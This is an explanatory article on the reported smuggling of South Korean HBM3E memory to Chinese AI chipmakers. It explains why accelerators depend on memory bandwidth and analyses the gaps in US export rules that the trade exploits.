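# Why recovered HBM3E memory is valuable to Chinese AI chipmakers, in light of the November 2026 smuggling reports

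## The November 2026 reports and the memory they concern

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the processor in the chips that train and run AI models. It consists of stacked layers of ordinary computer memory, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The restrictions hurt Chinese firms, especially Huawei, because they design their own AI accelerators (processors for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs) and China's memory makers can't produce enough HBM for them.

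In early November 2026, The Information reported in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* that South Korean HBM was still reaching China. According to the summary in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), smugglers pair memory from Samsung and SK hynix with processors too weak for any data centre to want, because US officials judge such a package by its processor rather than its memory. The packages enter mainland China through Hong Kong. Workshops then remove the memory, ruining a good deal of it, and discard the processors. The main buyers are customers of Huawei, which has asked some of them to find their own HBM, according to *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026) in the South Korean daily Herald Business.

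Most outlets picked up on the price. A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a single unit of HBM3E, the generation just behind the newest, had sold in China for "several hundred dollars" a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. That would be a thirteenfold rise from $300, or a little over fourfold from $900, and either is very large for a mass-produced component. An accelerator usually carries six to eight of these units, so the memory for one chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000, not counting the processor, the server or the electricity.

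The trade also seems to be getting crowded. A smuggler who orders his memory in South Korea told The Information that several other dealers now use his route, and that regulators are more likely to notice as more dealers join. He expects South Korean and US enforcement to tighten and plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year. His account fits the broker's $4,000 figure, since the high margins that price suggests would attract competitors, but each claim rests on a single dealer's word.

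Samsung and SK hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, when US restrictions on such sales took effect. These statements are consistent with The Information's account, in which intermediaries buy the memory and send it on, so neither manufacturer need have dealt with a Chinese customer. The statements don't establish how much either company knows about where its memory goes after the first sale. The Information pointed out that both could come under US scrutiny simply because their memory turns up in Chinese AI chips. This happened to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, after silicon it had made turned up in a Huawei product in 2024. The US government investigated, then ordered the company to stop exporting AI chips to China.

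### How good the evidence is

The Information's reporters spoke to unnamed smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* says The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and reported no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information itself called the full extent of the smuggling unclear.

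The smuggling route's existence is fairly believable, because The Information talked to people on both the selling and buying sides. The $4,000 price is less reliable, because it comes from one broker who makes his living in the market he was describing. His quoted sentence also leaves out important details, such as the unit's capacity and whether it was new or had already been removed from another package. The story contains no evidence of the trade's scale, and the dealers' accounts would be consistent with either a few thousand units a year or a few million.

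AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a policy commentary published in February, discussed a similar scheme in Taiwan that had apparently ended, and judged it likely that others would try the same thing or were already doing so. The incentive, it argued, is that South Korean memory is far better and far more plentiful than what China can make. This makes the November account less surprising but doesn't confirm any of it. Physical evidence is of limited help. Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator have found Samsung and SK hynix memory, according to TechRadar, but Huawei bought a great deal of South Korean HBM before the US restrictions took effect, and those stacks look no different from ones imported recently on throwaway processors.

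The technology press repeated the story within two days, which can make it look better attested than it is. 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, retold it for the South Korean paper Financial News, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* did the same in English. Neither adds new evidence. 서 wrote a fuller retelling, which is useful for the smuggler's remarks and SK hynix's reply. Stan told readers of The Next Web that the site had not independently verified the report. Only TechRadar added substance, by consulting the wording of the US rule and what analysts had published about the Taiwanese case in 2025. None of these writers found a second person to confirm the price, so every article that quotes $4,000 relies on the same broker.

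### What a stack is

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. It holds each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second (hence "dynamic"). In a laptop, the DRAM chips sit some distance from the processor, and data travels between them over a fairly narrow set of wires on the circuit board.

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell and changes the arrangement. A die is a single piece of silicon circuitry. The manufacturer piles up several DRAM dies, typically eight or twelve in recent products, and connects them with through-silicon vias, which are minute electrical links that run vertically through the silicon. At the bottom of the pile sits a base die that passes data between the memory above and the processor next door. The finished pile is a stack, and a stack is what the Shenzhen broker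 meant by a unit. (Some writers, AI Frontiers among them, call the bottom piece a logic die. The name is better kept for the silicon in an accelerator that does the calculating.)

To make an accelerator, a packaging company places one or more logic dies and several memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine wires that connect them. The finished assembly is called the package. Because the wires are short and numerous, the memory can deliver far more data per second while using less power.

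The memory maker finishes and tests the stack before it is joined to a processor, often by a different company in a different country. Stacks can therefore be sold separately, at their own price. According to AI Frontiers, this allowed Washington to restrict HBM separately from AI chips. A recovered stack, one removed from a package for use in another, also has value only because it is a separate part. Memory built into the same piece of silicon as the processor could not be removed.

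### The generations

What buyers pay for is mostly bandwidth, the amount of data per second that the memory can deliver to the processor. For a single stack the peak figure is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{bandwidth (GB/s)} = \frac{\text{data connections} \times \text{speed of each (Gbit/s)}}{8}$$

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, and the fastest versions run each of them at 9.6 gigabits per second, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Multiplying the two and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives about 1,230 gigabytes per second. A memory module in a good desktop computer has 64 data connections running at 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives about 51 gigabytes per second. The HBM3E stack is 24 times faster, mainly because it has 16 times as many connections; each connection is only 1.5 times as fast.

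SK hynix, working with the American chip designer AMD, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013 and began high-volume production in 2015. The first product to use it was an AMD graphics processor made mainly for video games. Nvidia's Tesla P100 brought HBM to the data centre in 2016. As AI models grew, HBM went from an expensive option to a necessity for high-end accelerators. The table gives typical top figures for each generation, though most generations also include smaller and slower versions.

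| Generation | Capacity of one stack | Peak bandwidth of one stack | Volume production from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1 GB | 128 GB/s | 2015 |
| HBM2 | 8 GB | 256 GB/s | 2016 |
| HBM2E | 16 GB | 460 GB/s | 2020 |
| HBM3 | 24 GB | 819 GB/s | 2022 |
| HBM3E | 36 GB | about 1,230 GB/s | 2024 |
| HBM4 | 36 GB | about 3,000 GB/s | 2026 |

A stack of Samsung's HBM4 has about 2.4 times the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack. Each connection runs at 11.7 gigabits per second, which 박 describes as a gain of 22 percent, and HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048. The Investor, a South Korean business site, reports that Samsung began sending customers samples of HBM4E, the next version, in May 2026 and SK hynix followed in June, with announced speeds of up to 16 gigabits per second for each connection.

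HBM3E comes in two common sizes, 24 gigabytes with eight DRAM dies and 36 gigabytes with twelve. This is one reason to be cautious about the broker's figure of $4,000 a stack, which works out at about $167 a gigabyte for the smaller size and about $111 for the larger. A buyer would surely not pay the same for both.

HBM3E is becoming outdated outside China. The research firm Counterpoint found that HBM3E cost less in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as 李 reported in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座*, and expected demand for HBM4 to build from the third quarter as Nvidia and AMD shipped systems designed around it. Yet the Shenzhen quotation suggests that HBM3E became several times more expensive in China over roughly the same period. The dates don't match exactly, and Counterpoint tracks what manufacturers earn while the broker was describing a grey market, but the mismatched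 dates are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Who makes it

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter of 2026, reported by 박, give SK hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). In February, AI Frontiers put the three companies' combined share of HBM wafer production at 97 percent.

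SK hynix has kept first place, but its lead has shrunk. A year earlier it had 64 percent and Samsung had 15, which left roughly 21 percent for Micron and put Samsung third. Samsung then held between 21 and 23 percent for three quarters, ending level with Micron at 21. In the next quarter Samsung gained twelve points, while SK hynix fell from 58 percent to 50. Samsung had started commercial shipments of HBM4 in February, and Counterpoint expects Samsung's share to keep growing as those shipments increase.

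The two South Korean companies together take about 83 percent of the world's HBM revenue, and that combined share matters more to the November story than the competition between them. Anyone who wants modern HBM in quantity, by whatever route, is very likely to end up with memory made by one of them, so the brands in The Information's account are unsurprising.

These figures leave almost no room for other makers. China's entrant is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading DRAM maker. In February, AI Frontiers said CXMT was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what the South Korean companies first made in 2016, and working on a newer generation that would still leave it three to four years behind. According to The Investor, people familiar with the company told The Information that it was three to five years behind and still struggled with low yields, meaning that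 too few of its units work.

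## Why an AI accelerator depends on its memory

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The memory built into a processor's logic die is extremely fast but can hold very few of them. The American company Groq designed a chip that uses only this kind of memory, and it holds 230 megabytes, according to Yuan and Long (2026) in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Its weights are therefore stored in the stacks beside the logic die, and they cross the interposer every time the processor needs them.

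The processor needs the model's weights constantly. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the processor fetches the weights of the model's first layer and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. It then fetches the second layer's weights, overwriting the first layer's, and continues to the last layer, which produces the token. Each token depends on the previous one, so the processor can't start the next until the current one is finished. By then the first layer's weights are no longer on the logic die, and the processor has to fetch all 70 gigabytes again.

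Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A current logic die can do hundreds of calculations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so it is idle most of the time. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers, and it has got worse since. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit calculations rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

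The processor waits much less while it reads a prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them. Engineers call this stage prefill and the writing of the answer decode. In Alibaba's Qwen3 model, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI.

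### The roofline rule

The number that separates the two stages is arithmetic intensity, the calculations a program does for each byte it moves from memory:

$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson turned it into a simple rule for how fast a chip can run a given program:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min\left(\text{peak calculation},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity}\right)$$

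Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of attainable speed against intensity rises in a straight line and then goes flat. The line flattens where intensity equals the processor's peak calculation rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, memory limits the speed, so a faster processor doesn't help. Faster memory stops helping once the line is flat.

Huawei puts the same compute die in two of its chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech setting out Huawei's plans, Xu (2025) gave the Ascend 950 series a peak of 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second. The corner,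 which is peak calculation rate divided by bandwidth, is therefore at 625 calculations per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT. On Yuan and Long's figures, it is at 591 for Nvidia's H100 and 412 for the H200.

Decoding for one user, with weights of one byte each, has an intensity of about 2 calculations per byte. Under the rule, the 950PR can then do at most 3.2 trillion calculations a second, about 0.3 percent of its peak, and the 950DT can do 8 trillion, or 0.8 percent. Memory bandwidth limits both chips so severely that the speed of their processors hardly matters.

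### The limit for one user

For a single user the rule reduces to something simpler. The processor must read all the weights for every token, so it can't write tokens faster than the memory can deliver the weights:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on either chip. The 950PR can generate at most 1,600 ÷ 70, or about 23 tokens a second, which is a comfortable reading pace. The 950DT can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57. If calculation were the only limit, either chip could generate about 7,100. The 950DT's limit is two and a half times as high as the 950PR's entirely because of its memory.

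These are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed four Nvidia GPUs as they generated text for a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With one of the models, an L4 reached about 81 percent of its ceiling and an H100 only 27 percent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but generated text only about four times as fast. Chen traced part of the loss to the time the host computer spends launching the many small steps needed to generate each token, which doesn't shrink when the memory gets faster. Recording the steps once and replaying them sped up the H100 by 26 percent and the L4 by 3 percent.

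So the 950DT could be less than 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR on small models. The ratio should be closer to 2.5 on large models, where each step reads more weights and the fixed overhead takes a smaller share of the time. Chen didn't test Huawei's chips, whose software is newer than Nvidia's and may be less efficient.

### Many users and the stored context

A data-centre chip almost always serves many users at once. If 50 people are using the same model, the processor can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 50 texts, which is called batching. The intensity rises from 2 to 100 and total output rises 50-fold, while each user still gets tokens at the same speed. By this arithmetic, the 950DT would need 125 users to reach the corner of its roofline, where calculation becomes the limit, and the 950PR would need 313. With more than 313 users, the two chips would perform identically.

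Even a Chinese company with plenty of customers can't buy the 950PR and stop worrying about HBM, because each user adds memory traffic of their own. To choose the next token, the model uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in the conversation, in every layer. Recalculating these lists each time would be very wasteful, so the system stores them in the KV cache. The processor reads a user's cache for every token it writes for that user, and one read can't serve several users because their conversations differ.

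The size of the cache depends on the model's design. A 70-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. That is 163,840 numbers per token, or about 164 kilobytes at one byte each. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, therefore takes 5.4 gigabytes. For the much larger Llama 3 405B, *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at 15.75 gigabytes for one user whose conversation is twice as long. For 32 such users it is 504 gigabytes, which is more than the model itself takes up.

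With the cache included, the time to write one token for every user is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{W + K \times C}{B},\ \frac{2PK}{F}\right)$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $K$ the number of users, $C$ the size of one user's cache, $B$ the bandwidth, $P$ the number of parameters and $F$ the peak calculation speed. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, use essentially this formula, with an extra term for the time chips spend coordinating with one another.

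The cache fills the memory, which caps the number of users, and it adds to the data the chip must read. The results below come from applying the formula to the two Ascend chips with conversations of 32,768 tokens. They are upper limits and ignore the memory that software needs for itself.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
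| One user with a short prompt | 23 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Users who fit at 32,768 tokens each | 10 | 13 |
| Speed for each of them | 13 tokens/s | 29 tokens/s |
| Total output | 129 tokens/s | 372 tokens/s |

Memory capacity limits the 950DT to 13 users, far short of 125. Its total output is nearly three times the 950PR's, so batching slightly widens the gap between the chips at this conversation length. More capacity wouldn't make calculation the limit again. Once a conversation passes roughly 3,500 tokens on the 950DT, or 1,400 on the 950PR, reading each user's cache takes longer than doing that user's calculations, however many users there are.

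*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured an H100 running large batches and found that memory bandwidth still limited it, although engineers had often assumed that calculation would become the limit in a large enough batch. For a model of 2.7 billion parameters, going from 1 request to 256 raised output about 34-fold. Multiplying by the weights became more efficient as the batch grew, but the intensity of attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, hardly changed. The models tested were small and fairly old, and newer designs do more calculations with each cached number. Even so, Davies and colleagues calculate intensities of about 42 for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3 with 32 users, both well under the 950DT's 250.

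Batching also makes each user wait longer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers and a partner company, reports that DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,943 tokens a second per chip when each user received a token at least every 50 milliseconds. Output fell to 538 tokens a second when the limit was tightened to 15 milliseconds. Those figures imply about 97 users per chip in the first case and 8 in the second. A company that wants both quick answers and many customers has to buy more bandwidth.

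### HBM beside LPDDR

LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones, is cheaper than HBM and easier for Chinese chipmakers to get. The table compares an HBM3E stack, running slightly below the speed of the fastest versions, with two older generations of HBM and a common LPDDR5 module. The figures for the older HBM and the LPDDR5 module come from Ma and Patterson. The last column gives the number of units needed to match the 950DT.

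| Memory | Data connections | Speed of each | Bandwidth | Units needed for 4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E stack | 1,024 | 3.6 Gbit/s | 461 GB/s | 9 |
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 Gbit/s | 819 GB/s | 5 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.2 Gbit/s | about 1,180 GB/s | 4 |
| LPDDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 Gbit/s | 51 GB/s | 79 |

An LPDDR5 connection runs at the same speed as an HBM3 one, so HBM3's whole advantage comes from the number of connections that the interposer allows. Wiring 79 modules to one chip across an ordinary circuit board would be too expensive. Newer LPDDR is somewhat faster, but most of the gap remains. Apple's Mac Studio, an expensive desktop computer with an unusually wide connection to its LPDDR5, reaches about 819 gigabytes a second, according to Yuan and Long, the same as one HBM3 stack.

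LPDDR stores more data per watt than HBM. Ma and Patterson's 16-gigabyte module draws about 3 watts, so it stores roughly five gigabytes per watt, against one for HBM. But HBM moves more data per watt, delivering 41 gigabytes a second against LPDDR5's 17. Matching the 1,638 gigabytes a second of their example HBM4 stack would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which would draw 96 watts instead of 40 and provide ten times the capacity, most of it unneeded.

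The 950PR probably uses memory of this kind. Xu described it as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It gives the whole chip 1.6 terabytes a second, less than two HBM3E stacks provide.

### Ways of needing less bandwidth

Designers choose how many bytes a model reads per token, and Chinese companies have worked hard to reduce that number. If they could reduce it far enough, recovered HBM3E would lose most of its appeal.

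The simplest method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 gigabytes, which frees memory capacity and doubles the 950PR's one-user ceiling to about 46 tokens a second. Quantization can reduce accuracy, though Zuo and colleagues found that their 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the official one across 16 benchmarks. The speedup also depends on software written for the particular chip. Chen tried three 4-bit methods on the L4, each of which should have cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to about a quarter of that. The measured times were 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds.

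But quantization also takes the 950DT to 114 tokens a second, so the faster chip is still two and a half times as fast. Most software remedies likewise get more output from the same bandwidth on every chip, which is the main weakness in the argument that they can replace HBM. A company with a fixed number of customers would need less HBM, but one that wants all the output it can get, as most AI companies do in 2026, would still pay extra for the faster memory. Epoch AI makes a similar point about competition with Nvidia, whose chips would benefit from the same advances.

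Speculative decoding uses idle processor time to read the model's weights from memory less often. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass through its weights. If each pass produced three tokens on average, the 950PR's ceiling would rise from 23 to nearly 70, before accounting for the time spent drafting. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the output keeps the same statistical distribution, so quality doesn't suffer, and that the speedup depends on how often the guesses are right. The draft model takes up some memory, and wrong guesses waste calculation. This waste doesn't reduce speed while the processor would otherwise be idle, but it can slow a big batch of short conversations, which leaves less idle time.

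#### Sparse models

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. For a single user, this cuts the weights read from memory per token 18-fold. The system still has to hold every expert in memory because the next token may need any of them, and at one byte per parameter the weights would need five 950DTs. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory, puts R1's memory use at 670 gigabytes for weights plus 1 gigabyte of cache per user at a 32,000-token context, and treats serving it to many users as limited by both memory capacity and bandwidth.

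The bandwidth saving also shrinks as the number of users grows. R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so a large batch uses nearly all of them, and each expert handles only about 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs about 148 users to stay busy with an ordinary model at 4-bit precision, but would need around 4,700 with R1. To counter this, DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 chips and served thousands of users at once, which raised processor use to about 20 to 25 percent of peak. This requires a very good network and very many customers.

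The newest and strongest case for clever design is M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax released on 3 December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them per token, according to MiniMax (2026). Its sparse attention looks up only a small part of the stored context for each token. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters the calculation and that the system directly uses solid-state drives. Ordinary flash drives are hundreds of times slower than HBM, so using them presumably works only because the model uses so little of the data at any moment. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months.

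The Chinese model M4 generates 1,589 tokens a second per Ascend 950DT chip while giving each user 100 tokens a second, according to the Chinese news article *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (中国宁波网, 2026). The article puts M4's output per chip about three times higher than that of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13 percent of its computing power.

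That is impressive engineering, but it is poor evidence that HBM has become unnecessary. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. The 13 percent also overstates the 950DT's handicap, because decoding depends mostly on bandwidth, and the 950DT has about half the bandwidth of Nvidia's chip. Most importantly, the 950DT is the Ascend with the fast memory, so a good result on the 950PR would be much more relevant. Yan himself gave M4 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu.

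#### Splitting the work

Prefill doesn't need fast memory, so a company can do it on chips without HBM and keep the HBM for decode. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 280 trillion calculations, which take at least 0.28 seconds on either Ascend. Reading the weights once takes 0.04 seconds on the 950PR and less than 0.02 on the 950DT, and it happens during the calculation, so the 950PR's slower memory doesn't delay prefill. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

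Splitting the stages means sending every user's cache over the network from one group of chips to the other, and the operator has to keep the two groups in balance. The bigger limitation is that decode still needs as much bandwidth as before. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's deployment had ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill. If all those servers carried the same amount of HBM, moving prefill elsewhere would free only about an eleventh of it. The share would be larger for software agents that read long documents and write short replies, and Xu cited the growing length of prompts as a reason for making the 950PR. But *FengHuang* finds that sparser models are pushing prefill towards the memory limit too.

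#### Doing without HBM altogether

Bandwidth adds up across chips, so two and a half 950PRs have as much as one 950DT. In that sense HBM can be replaced for decoding, but the substitute needs two and a half times as many compute dies, along with the packaging, electricity and networking to go with them, and coordinating the chips takes time. In Davies and colleagues' model of chips with HBM3E, using 16 times as many chips, 128 instead of 8, raises the speed of Llama 3 405B for a single user ninefold, from 86 to 776 tokens a second.

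Other kinds of memory have their own problems. Yuan and Long estimate that holding DeepSeek-R1 entirely in on-chip memory, at four bits per weight, would take about 1,700 of Groq's chips. Ma and Patterson favour high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM and could hold ten times as much as HBM at a similar reading speed. But it is slow to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit weights but not the KV cache. They conclude that systems would still need ordinary DRAM.

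Patel, Kourabi and colleagues went further in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), judging LPDDR unsuitable for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning, or for large-scale serving. During reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of practice answers, so decode speed matters in training too. The 950PR shows that their judgment was too broad for prefill, but it holds up better for decode at scale.

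Yuan and Long make the best case for slower memory, in a paper promoting a Skymizer card that uses ordinary DDR5. A $28,000 server with these cards runs DeepSeek-R1 for two users at about 20 tokens a second each. They put the cost at about $12 per million tokens, compared with $21 on a $350,000 server with eight H100s and only 16 users. For a hospital or small company that wants its own machine, slow memory could well be the better purchase. But on a cluster of 96 H100s with thousands of users, they put the cost at $0.26 per million tokens, 46 times cheaper than on the DDR5 server. Huawei's large cloud customers are competing with clusters like that.

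## What US export rules ban and what they leave out

The American restrictions on HBM come from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rule is mostly about chipmaking machinery, but it also requires a licence for anyone sending HBM to China. BIS noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and said it wanted to slow the country's efforts to make such chips.

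### What the rule covers

The rule applies to HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth (GB/s)}}{\text{area (mm}^2\text{)}}$$

A stack covers roughly 100 square millimetres, so HBM2 scores a little under 3, HBM2E more than 4 and HBM3E more than 10. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, while ordinary computer memory fell below it. Patel and colleagues later described the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, but it also covers HBM2E and HBM2.

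BIS chose density because chipmakers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using a larger number of small stacks, each under the limit, at little extra cost. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, if it is dense enough.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM, and Chinese buyers spent those four weeks stocking up.

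Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM outside the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods because their makers used American technology, software or tools. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that adding HBM to the control list brought foreign-made stacks under a rule of this kind that already applied to advanced processors. Few chipmakers could escape it by avoiding American equipment. In another part of the December rule, BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip has passed through at least one American tool.

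A seller needs a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The seller also needs one if it knows the memory is going to a Chinese-headquartered company in any other country. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for foreign companies' operations in China.

The rules also exempt American and allied companies that send memory out for packaging, on conditions that show how seriously BIS took the risk of diversion. The memory must have a density below 3.3, which by the arithmetic above allows HBM2 but nothing later. The exporter must ship it directly to the packaging site, and distributors can't use the exemption. If the packaging site is Chinese, the exporter must get the finished chips back and count the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the exporter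 must stop shipping until it has explained the discrepancy, and must tell BIS if the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### Memory inside a package

The HBM controls apply to HBM on its own. A technical note in the rule excludes packages that contain both HBM and a logic chip, "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". BIS assesses those packages as processors.

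The main measure for processors is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. A data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or above, or at lower scores if it packs its performance into a small area of silicon. Huawei's Ascend 950, which does 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, would score 8,000. The score doesn't depend on how much memory is in the package or how fast that memory is.

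BIS explained this by saying that its concern was HBM shipped as a stand-alone product, and that once the memory was built into a larger product, the controls on that product were "sufficient". This is sensible for a powerful accelerator, which needs a licence anyway. It also avoids restricting harmless goods. BIS mentioned that HBM sometimes goes into consumer electronics that are of no interest to advanced AI developers. But the reasoning fails if a workshop can remove a stack in usable condition, because the buyer then has the HBM regardless of how powerful the original processor was.

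BIS foresaw a simple version of this workaround. The same note still restricts HBM that is permanently attached to a logic chip serving only as a control interface, so adding a simple controller to a stack doesn't exempt it. TechRadar credits the agency for this but says it failed to account for a processor designed to do nothing useful.

### Whether the exports are legal

Tom's Hardware called the November packages legal exports in its headline. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) also called an earlier trade "technically allowed" because the rule banned only unpackaged HBM. The exporters could point out that each package contains a processor, that the memory serves it, and that the exclusion sets no minimum for how good the processor must be. They could also quote BIS's statement that controls on the finished product are enough.

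TechRadar doubts that processing can be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory.

The disagreement is over the word "function", which the note doesn't define. It could mean what the circuit does when switched on, in which case even a weak processor qualifies. Or it could include the package's purpose, in which case a processor that the buyer throws away hardly counts. The first reading makes the word "dominant" nearly redundant, since almost any package with working logic would pass. It also fits poorly with the sentence about control interfaces, which shows that BIS didn't intend every logic chip to exempt the memory packaged with it. If The Information's account is accurate, TechRadar's argument is more convincing. A company with some real customers for its weak processor would have a stronger defence.

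The condition of the chips could also matter. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the packages in the earlier trade held "non-functional chips". If they meant that literally, processing was not a function of those packages, and the description of the trade five months earlier as technically allowed was too generous.

BIS notes in the rule that a shipment may also need a licence because of its end use or the parties involved, whatever the goods are. Since 2019, Huawei has been on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that suppliers need special licences to deal with. A dealer who knows that the memory is meant for Huawei may therefore need a licence even if the package passes the technical test.

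### What happens after Hong Kong

According to Stan, couriers carry the packages over the border from Hong Kong. "Smuggling" describes that leg better than the shipment to Hong Kong, because secretly carrying any commercial goods over the border is a customs offence, while openly shipping a package to Hong Kong under a defensible classification may break no law.

Since December 2020, US law has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export-control purposes, so a package that needs a licence for Shenzhen also needs one for Hong Kong. Moving it on from Hong Kong to the mainland counts as a transfer within one country. BIS regulates such transfers when the end use or end user changes, and the rule requires a licence to transfer controlled HBM within China as well as to ship it there.

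This appears to close the loophole on paper, but the US can do little to enforce it. Once a workshop has separated a stack from its processor, the stack is stand-alone HBM with a density well above 2. Selling it to a Huawei customer gives it a new use and a new owner. Under the rule's wording, that sale would seem to need a US licence, even if every earlier step was lawful. But the seller and the buyer are both in mainland China, where American investigators can't go and the authorities don't want to keep memory away from Huawei. According to 서, one broker told The Information that he doesn't regard himself as a smuggler and is contributing to his motherland.

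The companies that the US and its allies can reach are further up the supply chain. They are the designers of the throwaway processors, the packaging companies, the distributors and the memory makers.

### CoAsia and Faraday

In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie of the research firm SemiAnalysis named several such companies. They alleged that CoAsia Electronics, the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others. They said Faraday had the packaging company SPIL combine the memory with a cheap logic die, then shipped the result to China, where the buyers could remove the memory. They suspected that someone had deliberately attached the memory weakly.

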